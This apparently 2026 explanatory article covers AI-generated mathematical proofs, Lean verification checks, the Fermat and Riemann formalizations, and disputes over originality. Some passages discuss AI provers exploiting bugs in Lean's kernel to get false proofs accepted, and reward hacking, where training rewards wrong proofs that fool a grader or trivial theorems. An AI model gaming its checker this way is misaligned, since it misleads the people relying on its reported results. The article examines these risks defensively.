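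The confirmed results are small but real contributions. One compares two ways of computing a function with a matrix, monotone span programs and monotone rank programs. For a certain function of *m* pairs of inputs, a span program with 2*m* rows is enough, but a rank program of the kind in question needs exactly *m* × 2<sup>*m*</sup> rows. With ten pairs, that is 20 rows compared with 10,240.

The rejected outputs included invalid arguments, proofs of weaker statements than those posed in the papers, and rediscoveries of known results. It is also unclear how much the loop contributed. Zámečník and colleagues used only one prover in each of the 3,800 runs, so they did not test the parallel search, and they did not compare Bolzano with giving the same problems directly to the underlying model.

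The experiment does show that a general model can now produce candidate proofs faster than experts can check them. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 created the same problem. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI's authors have since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

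### Four checks on a claimed Lean proof

Lean code written by an AI system is not automatically trustworthy. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the Xena blog, set out four questions to ask about such a proof. Nine days later, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib used these questions to certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intend. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that for every number *N* there is a prime *p* larger than *N* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. If someone accidentally writes "there is an *N*" instead of "for every *N*", then *N* = 1 and *p* = 3 prove the altered statement. Lean would correctly accept that proof, but the conjecture would remain open. The best protection is a statement that many experts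 have already examined, and Mathlib had one for the Riemann hypothesis.

The code must compile, which means someone else can run the files through Lean without errors. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) reports that many proofs from amateurs and AI systems fail even this check. Passing it shows little, because Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and normally gives only a warning.

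A theorem's name doesn't guarantee that the code proves the intended statement. The author may have altered a definition, added an axiom, or made contradictory assumptions a few lines earlier, from which anything can be proved. To rule this out, a trusted person writes a short file that contains the intended statement and imports only Mathlib. A tool such as comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement and uses only the permitted axioms. People can read the short file carefully and let the computer check the proof, which may be millions of lines long.

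The kernel is software and can have bugs, so programmers have written other kernels in different languages to check proofs independently. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists Lean's official kernel, two newer checkers called con-leche and con-ron, and several from third parties. According to Mint, these programs read an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

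This last check became more important in 2026, because AI systems got very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and in the other checkers. Lean's developers responded partly by using AI themselves. Under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, Claude wrote con-leche and a proof that it is consistent, meaning that no collection of theorems it accepts can contradict itself. De Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this proof has limits. It assumes that set theory is consistent, it relies on Lean's official kernel, which checked it, and it does not rule out a compiler fault that makes con-leche misbehave. Con-ron, a version written in another programming language, Rust, is very unlikely to suffer from the same compiler fault.

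An AI system might also look for a bug to exploit because that is easier than finding a proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls this concern theoretical and says he has not seen an agent attempt it unless someone asked it to. But a model can exploit a bug without planning to. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss recalled that some proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, a formal prover, were not proofs. A bug in an old version of Lean had sometimes filled a gap without warning. If training rewards every proof that Lean accepts, it will reinforce whatever triggers such a bug, even if nothing in the model represents it as cheating. A standard command that lists a proof's axioms would have caught the problem.

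A proof can pass all four checks and still be trivial. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but not interesting. Jiang and colleagues add that a kernel doesn't show whether a result is new or who contributed what. Answering those questions still requires a literature search and a record of how people and machines did the work.

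### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

General models can easily write proofs in prose, but these are hard to check. A model that could translate them into Lean would remove much of the difficulty, because Lean proofs are easy to check but have been slow to write. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had done this for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and it was so hard to formalize that Buzzard had funding for a five-year project that aimed only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s.

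Claude's run lasted from 7 to 17 August. Dozens of agents worked in parallel, running on a general-purpose research model rather than a specialized prover. They generated about six billion tokens and produced about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems, not counting the small lemmas inside individual files.

In earlier, failed attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the final proof, excluding automatically generated boilerplate, came from those attempts, so the eleven days do not include all the work that went into it.

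The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved the project to Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University had built. The platform centers on a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab involved. An agent trying to prove a theorem can post two simpler statements and prove that together they imply it. Other agents can then work on both at the same time. The tree records what remains to be done, so no agent has to keep the whole plan in its context window. Each statement also has a plain-language description, which helps agents find and reuse earlier results.

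A plan like this can waste a lot of work if one of the posted statements is false. Lean won't accept a proof of a false statement, but agents could spend days looking for one or build other results on the statement. So they usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a case from the last day in which one agent approved a false lemma based on an argument, and another found a counterexample by calculating a particular case. The agents' predictions were less reliable than their proofs. They had estimated that one step would take weeks, and it took a little over two hours.

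Claude worked largely by itself to formalize a proof that people had supplied. During the run, people wrote no mathematics or Lean code except the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally commented on priorities, as in "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents followed three mathematicians' 1995 account of Wiles's proof, used Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from two human formalization projects. Buzzard explained in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above, and that an earlier formalization by other people covers the smaller odd primes.

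After Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, the full proof still needed checking, because the platform checks each proof separately and assumes the statements that proof relies on. One of the agents told the project's readers to describe the theorem as proved on the platform "pending the independent re-check". The team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems and built them as a single Lean project. Comparator confirmed that the final statement was the intended one, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the proof. Buzzard also compiled the code and ran comparator himself.

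The result is hard to read and maintain. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude reported that about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files duplicate one in another file. Moving to a newer version of Lean meant changing 26% of the proof files. Buzzard thinks that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new from the formalization about Fermat's Last Theorem, which hardly anyone doubted. He was excited because it suggests that computers will soon be able to check new research as it appears.

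It is unclear how soon this will be affordable. Buzzard has £1 million for his project and wonders whether Anthropic spent more. In a smaller test, Anthropic's researchers took three days and three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

The formalization is better evidence that a general model can sustain work than that it can be original. Over eleven days, the model had to define concepts, divide up a huge task and recover from its own mistakes. Experts had to translate a handful of competition problems for AlphaProof, whereas Claude wrote tens of thousands of formal statements itself.

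### Checkable rewards

Lean also helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics, because it can grade proofs automatically during reinforcement learning. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a theorem and Lean accepts one. The successful attempt scores 1 and the others score 0, for an average of 0.125. A common training method compares each attempt with that average. The successful attempt is 0.875 above it, so training makes its steps more likely. Each failed attempt is 0.125 below it, so its steps become slightly less likely. Nobody has to read the proofs or show the model how to find one.

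If all eight attempts fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing. Training therefore needs a large supply of hard problems that the model can sometimes solve, which is one reason researchers build systems that propose their own theorems.

The grader's reliability matters a great deal when correct proofs are rare. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 attempts at hard problems, 20 are correct. If a language model grades them and accepts 19 of the correct proofs and 10% of the wrong ones, it accepts 98 wrong proofs, and about 84% of the rewards go to mistakes. Training on those rewards would mostly teach the proof-writing model to produce wrong proofs that look convincing. The problem gets worse as the questions get harder, because the share of correct attempts falls. A properly configured Lean checker accepts almost no wrong proofs of the statement it is given, even when correct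 ones are rare.

Automatic checking is also useful outside training. Lean has a public leaderboard for hard formalization problems where comparator verifies every solution, so no panel of judges is needed. Anthropic reports that Claude often formalizes parts of an argument while looking for a new proof, and that it appears to do this to test its ideas, much as it runs numerical simulations.

Few other fields have anything like a proof-checking kernel. Software tests cover only the cases someone thought to include. Testing a chemical prediction in the laboratory takes much longer and costs more than running a kernel. For a legal argument or an economic policy, the graders are people, who may disagree, or language models, which have the weakness just described. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI will improve in those fields. Some skills that models learn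 from mathematics, such as noticing a gap in an argument, may carry over, but training cannot correct their mistakes in the new field as reliably.

The same limit applies within mathematics. Lean can check a proof of a chosen statement, but it cannot judge whether the statement was worth proving. A system rewarded only for producing correct theorems could earn unlimited rewards by proving sums such as 2 + 3 = 5.

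## The new theorems of 2026 and how original they are

Hardly anyone doubted that the best-known results of 2026 were worth proving, because mathematicians had posed most of the problems decades earlier and failed to solve them. The results differ a good deal in how much people contributed to them and how well they have been checked.

### From unit distances to Navier–Stokes

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and a large square grid gives about two for every point. Cleverly scaled grids give more, but their advantage grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> once *n* is large enough. On 20 May 2026, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean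 certificate*, an internal OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements with *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs for a fixed δ, so the conjecture is false. If δ were 0.01, an arrangement of 10<sup>200</sup> points would have about 100 pairs for every point.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) recounts that the company was evaluating an unreleased model at the time. Independent mathematicians then checked the proof. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*, a November study in *PNAS* reported that another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had reproduced the result on its own in eight attempts. The disproof had been public for six months by then, so the reproduction is good evidence only if the model could not have learned of the disproof.

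In July AI systems produced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The first conjecture is that in any network without a bridge (a link whose removal would cut the network in two), one can choose loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. In a cube, for example, every edge lies on the outlines of exactly two faces. A proof has to cover every such network, so someone has to check the whole argument. The Jacobian conjecture is that a map built from polynomials has an inverse also built from polynomials if the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a nonzero constant. An explicit counterexample is much easier to check, because a computer algebra system can calculate the determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output, which rules out an inverse.

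On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, found by an internal version of Astra, in fields from high-dimensional geometry to group theory. People wrote up the results with the model's help, and the model formalized them. The release was 249 pages long, and its files listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", so people outside the company could then judge the results only by the Lean code.

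The Navier–Stokes result followed in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves, and the famous question is whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, with some quantity such as speed becoming infinite. In the forced version, an outside force also pushes on the fluid. A mathematician can design this force to drive the fluid towards a breakdown, so a result of this kind leaves open whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

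Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann proof, was working on these questions in a personal capacity with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They posted papers showing that certain fluid equations can break down under a smooth outside force. On the same day, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI announced its own result on the forced Navier–Stokes problem and credited it to AI agents. Buckmaster accused the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck of pushing him to remove Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge also alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, and that the company denied this.

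The dispute affects how original the agents' work can be considered. If they started from the two mathematicians' ideas, they discovered less themselves, although turning those ideas into a finished proof would still have been hard. Until someone publishes a record of what the agents had access to, the Navier–Stokes result is weak evidence for either side.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists more than a hundred of the families. One manuscript claims that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. Another claims that Borsuk's conjecture, about cutting a shape into pieces of smaller diameter, fails in nine dimensions.

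The best-known claim in theoretical computer science was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how well a computer can approximate the best answer to a hard problem. Suppose you want to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard method guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems known.

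The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI made the release on the recommendation of an advisory group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Besides withdrawing three papers, OpenAI had to correct others whose errors invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to turn out correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the majority without Lean proofs.

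The writing was also uneven. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

OpenAI published three further claims on 26 October, including one that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. This hypothesis says, roughly, that solving a basic logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no unknowns takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*, and computer scientists have built many other results on it. For this release, the company tried something new by asking outside experts to act as "shepherds", each organizing a group to understand a result. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the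 manuscripts as "raw research data". This description is fair, so the number of manuscripts is a poor measure of the number of theorems.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis has much stronger verification. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + … extended to nearly all complex numbers *s*. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½.

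The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is off by about 38,000. If the hypothesis holds, the error there cannot exceed about 1.1 million, and this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number. The generalized version extends the hypothesis to relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet *L*-functions. They describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 19, 23, which leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

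Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about finite number systems, such as the remainders after division by a prime *p*. That statement limits how far the number of solutions to an equation like *y*² = *f*(*x*) can be from *p*. Stepanov built an auxiliary polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* roots, counted with multiplicity, so if every solution is a root of multiplicity *m*, there are at most *D*/*m* solutions. If the degree is 1,000 and the multiplicity is 10, there are at most 100 solutions. The hard part is making the multiplicity high while keeping the degree low.

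Mathematicians detect the multiplicity of a root by taking derivatives. A number is a root of multiplicity at least 3 if the polynomial and its first two derivatives are all zero there. But whole numbers have no derivatives, so nobody could carry Stepanov's argument over directly to the zeta function.

Alpöge's contribution was to find a setting where something else could take the place of multiplicity. He knew of an easier case in which two different ideas worked well together, and he steered the project towards a similar situation in the real problem. The substitute for multiplicity is a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift takes an automorphic form, which is a highly symmetric function, and produces another with a different group of symmetries. In the proof, each lift acts roughly as one more unit of multiplicity.

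Alpöge singled out the length of this chain as Claude's contribution. The argument adds up contributions from prime powers up to a cutoff *X*, and Claude suggested using √*X* lifts, as International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* describes. A cutoff of one million would give a chain of 1,000 lifts. Alpöge expected other mathematicians to find this astonishing. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he admitted that he had not mastered some of the mathematics in the parts Claude worked out.

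This account of who did what comes almost entirely from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He took his description of Claude's parts from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". He released the proof in the week that Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, but called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation was false. These are reasons to be careful about the exact division of labour, but they don't affect whether the theorem is true, which people can check without trusting him or Anthropic.

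He released 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean. He published no conventional paper, because a full machine-written version would have been unreadable. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities. Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis is short enough for anyone with some training to read: if zeta is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½.

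The communities' certificate covers the original hypothesis. The files contain four more theorems, including the generalized version for Dirichlet *L*-functions, and Sutherland checked all five. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the exported proof is about 62 gigabytes and that the newest version of the con-leche checker accepted it in a little over three minutes. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped without a verdict because they did not support a kind of definition the proof uses. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks on the university's servers and also found no errors.

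Alpöge predicted that the proof would be "massively simplified, likely immediately". On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version with the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that this version passed every check, including those by six different kernels.

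A human-readable explanation is taking longer. Rubinstein wrote a guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, and the draft of 22 November is 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory but proves none of them outright. The Lean proof has no such gaps, so the thirteen hypotheses show how much a human reader still had to take on trust from the computer at that stage.

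The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that any award would have to wait until formal verification was complete. He called the announcement historic and said he expected it would take time to understand the proof. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) relays his remarks and reports that no journal had published a complete human-readable account as of December.

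### The claims of late November

Two days after the certificate, Anthropic published a proof of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI published its own proof later the same day. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that a quantity called the permanent is much harder to compute than the determinant. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger tables, the minus signs let many terms cancel, which makes the determinant quick to compute. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and Valiant's conjecture is that none exists.

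Anthropic's proof shows that any circuit of additions and multiplications for the permanent of an *n* × *n* table must have size at least about exp((log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup>). This bound outgrows every polynomial, because *n*<sup>*k*</sup> equals exp(*k* log *n*), which the bound exceeds once (log *n*)<sup>1/3</sup> is larger than *k*. It is still far below the size of the best known circuits, about 2<sup>*n*</sup>. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both companies supplied Lean proofs. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that three independent checkers had accepted Anthropic's, but that there was no public record of a full review by mathematicians.

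OpenAI posted nine more papers on 24 November, with less evidence to support them. One is about multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices, or tables of numbers. The school method takes about *n*³ multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had reduced it to about 2.37. Many experts believed that it could get as close to 2 as anyone liked. In October OpenAI claimed a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. The new paper claims that no method can have a lower exponent, because any method needs at least *n*<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions. For *n* = 1,000, that minimum is about 2.8 million, compared with the billion multiplications of the school method.

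The proof works by contradiction. If matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4, circuits that check several independent lists for repeated entries could be smaller than that task allows. The technology site iXBT explains in *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) that the Lean proof covers only circuits that do not use division, while the paper's claim allows division. This gap is probably small, because Strassen showed in the 1970s that division does not help with problems of this kind, at least over infinite number systems. At the time of the report, no independent expert review had been announced. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* also mentions an incompatible claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the best exponent is 2.

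Another of the papers, a 57-page one from OpenAI, claims to disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. The diameter of such a shape is the largest number of edges you might have to walk along to get from one corner to another. For a cube it is 3. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter is never more than the number of faces minus the dimension, which for a cube is 6 − 3. That turned out to be false, but mathematicians still hoped that the weaker polynomial conjecture was true, meaning that the diameter is never more than some fixed polynomial in those two numbers.

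*OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that computers had checked the proof but no mathematician had verified it, and that OpenAI had not disclosed what it asked the model to do or how much people steered the result. The source is a small news site, so the claim needs better confirmation.

The reported sunflower result from the same day has even less support and should count as unverified for now. It is easy to confuse with an earlier paper that is not OpenAI's, *Proof of the Erdős-Szemerédi sunflower conjecture* (Bucić, He and Lee, 2026). A sunflower is a collection of sets in which every pair has the same overlap, like petals around a centre. The earlier paper, from October, proved a conjecture from the 1970s about how large a collection of subsets can get without containing a sunflower of a given size.

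Aaronson (2026) is more trusting. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, he writes that he now assumes any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise, and he has no patience with people who seize on small differences between the Lean proof and the prose. He is surely right about results with a complete Lean proof, but his assumption seems too generous as a general rule, since OpenAI had withdrawn or corrected several papers only weeks earlier.

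### Successes and attempts

A common objection is that these theorems come from mass search, in which a company tries thousands of problems and publishes only its successes. OpenAI's own figures support this description. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model tackled roughly 4,000 problems. Its success rate was about 9% if each of the 372 families counts as one success, or about 18% if every manuscript counts.

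The successes took little time or money. OpenAI said a result took ChatGPT Pro about three hours of reasoning on average. If the failures took as long, the whole effort came to 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for every family of results. For the ten results in August, thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read the figure as per problem and pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

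Trying many problems does not make a verified proof less reliable. A researcher who tests 4,000 useless drugs at the usual 5% threshold will get about 200 positive results by chance, but Lean doesn't accept false proofs at anything like that rate. The selection does matter for estimating how likely the system is to solve the next problem someone gives it. Sutherland thinks OpenAI should publish the problems its model failed to solve. That would help a good deal, because researchers could see whether the failures were harder than the successes or needed a different kind of thinking.

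Fixed lists of problems give a better idea of the success rate than headlines, which would be a misleading guide to what happens when someone picks an open problem and asks for a proof. On FrontierMath Erdős, models working to a fixed budget solved 2 of 68 problems, or about 3%. Although this rate is low, it is remarkable for a machine, since a typical mathematician would expect to solve none of the problems in a few hours.

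First Proof is a challenge made up of research-level problems that leading experts set after solving them themselves. At least two of the problems had been open for years before that. In February OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and published its attempts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that complete arguments in specialized fields are hard to verify without expert review. In First Proof's refereed batches, experts therefore judge the answers. This makes the challenge slow and small, but neither the company nor the model chooses which problems count.

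The objection about search is also weaker than its supporters think. Thousands of mathematicians have worked on famous problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, and hardly any have solved one, but nobody concludes that those who do are merely lucky. Blind search also cannot produce a long proof. With just ten plausible options at each of 100 steps, there would be 10<sup>100</sup> proofs to try, so a system that succeeds in a few hours must be very good at guessing which steps will work.

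### Whether the proofs only recombine known ideas

The charge of recombination is harder to assess because it can mean several things. The most serious version is that a model's proof presents someone else's argument as new. One of the August results improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. According to Scientific American, its proof depends on an argument that first appeared in a 2016 paper by a researcher named Miller and a collaborator, but OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Miller said that this "points to research misconduct".

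This shows that a result can be new even if its key idea is not. A Lean check doesn't detect such borrowing, and a model may have learned an idea from a paper in training without being able to identify the source.

Many of the other proofs combine old tools in ways that experts had not managed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs about the permanent both seem to end with diagonalization, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalization builds an object that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Before that step, both proofs shorten or compress the circuits in some highly nontrivial way. Researchers knew about diagonalization long before Valiant posed his problem, and a well-known research programme had attacked a closely related question for years with much heavier mathematics that neither proof uses. Even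 if the proofs only recombine known tools, specialists had not managed to do so in the 47 years since Valiant posed the problem.

The Riemann proof is similar. Stepanov's method and theta lifts were already known, and Alpöge supplied the idea of combining something like them. But Claude chose to use √*X* lifts without direction from any earlier work. Turing's point about originality applies here, because human mathematicians also learn their tools from other people. A theorem whose proof used nothing already known would be very strange.

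The remaining distinction is Aguirre's, between transforming existing work and building new frameworks. There is some evidence that the models can build new frameworks. The October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture uses a new kind of code, meaning a scheme for representing information so that a few random checks reveal errors. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for most of her career, called it "completely new" and "bizarre" in messages to Aaronson, her husband, and wrote that it was neither of the two codes that experts would have expected. She suspected that a more natural proof might exist. Root.cz reports that several of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. The usual test of a framework is whether other mathematicians find it useful, and that takes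 years.

In a November study, models reproved the 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. The study gives some evidence about whether models can construct proofs, but it can't show whether they can discover new theorems, because people have known these for more than two thousand years.

### How much people steered

The theorems also vary in how much people directed the models. Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis and had tried to learn every tool that might matter for it. He chose the approach and recognized which easier case to imitate. Another user with the same model might well have failed. So the proof is stronger evidence of what an expert and a model can do together than of what the model could have done alone.

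A result about minimum spanning trees is at the other extreme. Given a set of towns and the cost of a road between each pair, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest network that connects them all. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that finds one in time proportional to the number of possible roads, without using random choices. Finding such a method had been an open problem for decades, and Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" with minimal intellectual help from people. They verified the argument, simplified it and made it clearer. Researchers have an incentive to claim ideas for themselves, so this account is more convincing than a company's praise of its own model.

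The October release also limits how much human guidance can explain, because people could not have guided the model through 4,000 problems as closely as Alpöge guided Claude. They may still have chosen the problems and written the instructions with care. Readers have no information about how much guidance went into the Hirsch paper.

In the best-documented cases, people mostly supplied the problem, a direction or the checking. Their steering would be a strong objection if they had supplied the hard parts. Doctoral students often get the same help from a supervisor, and we don't usually conclude that they lack general intelligence. But students are expected to need less of it over time. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the models can also choose a promising direction, and a finished proof rarely contains enough information to tell.

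### Whether the proofs bring understanding

Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true, not just that it is. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said he was "super excited" that the Riemann hypothesis had been solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. He pointed out that no human yet fully understood the proof. After the October release, Aaronson wrote that hardly any of the proofs appeared to have been understood by anyone. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she needed AI to read it. When she asked Astra for the main properties of one construction, it had to piece them together from claims scattered through the paper.

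*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that even the mathematicians who advise OpenAI described the October release as "the beginning, not the completion". The Association for Human Mathematics went further. It called the publication of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power instead of scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

A proof that nobody understands can still be useful. Number theorists have proved many results by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and those that need only the version for Dirichlet *L*-functions no longer depend on an assumption. The same is true of a result about quantum computing. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that if a polynomial takes values between 0 and 1 on strings of bits and varies by a reasonable amount, then at least one bit substantially influences its value. They had already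 shown that this would rule out a certain class of very large quantum speedups on most inputs when an AI system proved the conjecture in November. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the consequence followed at once.

People can also come to understand a proof after it has been found, and AI can help them. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shrank from 17 million lines to 76,000 in five days, although a shorter formal proof is not necessarily one that people can follow. Khanna and his colleagues turned the spanning-tree argument into a paper that other researchers can read. Mathematicians have always had to work through difficult proofs, but in 2026 proofs began to arrive much faster than anyone could understand them.

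The lack of human understanding is weak evidence about general intelligence, since a person can also have a correct idea and explain it badly. Failure by the models to recognize what mattered in their own work would be stronger evidence, and the matrix multiplication paper may be an example. While reading it, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed that one of its intermediate steps was a major result in its own right. The result is that a general circuit for spotting repeats in a list of *n* items needs at least *n*(log *n*)<sup>*a*</sup> gates, for some positive *a*. Since the early 1970s, the best bounds researchers had proved for general circuits on problems of this sort grew only in proportion to *n*.

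Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the bound has not yet been independently confirmed and that OpenAI had not announced it as a discovery. Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone on the team had noticed its significance before publication.

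## Whether AI can find good questions

Knowing what to ask includes noticing that a result matters, as Zamir and Williams did when they read OpenAI's matrix paper. People who say AI doesn't know what to ask may mean that it cannot state new conjectures, choose well among known open problems, or frame a question nobody had thought of, and the evidence differs for each claim.

The history of relativity shows the difference between working on a known problem and framing a new one. In the 1880s physicists believed that a medium called the ether carried light. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the small differences in light's travel time that the Earth's motion through the ether should have caused, and found none. Hendrik Lorentz asked the obvious question, why the effect didn't show, and proposed that objects moving through the ether shorten by just enough to hide it. Asimov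 Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* contrasts this with Albert Einstein's approach, which was to ask what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time. His answer made the ether unnecessary.

### AM and Graffiti

Computers have generated conjectures for about fifty years. Douglas Lenat's program AM, which he wrote at Stanford in the 1970s, started with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets and lists, and some 250 rules of thumb for extending them. It kept a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalizing it. Each task had a score that combined the worth of the concept with the strength of the reasons for the task. AM carried out the highest-scoring task, and the results changed the scores of the others.

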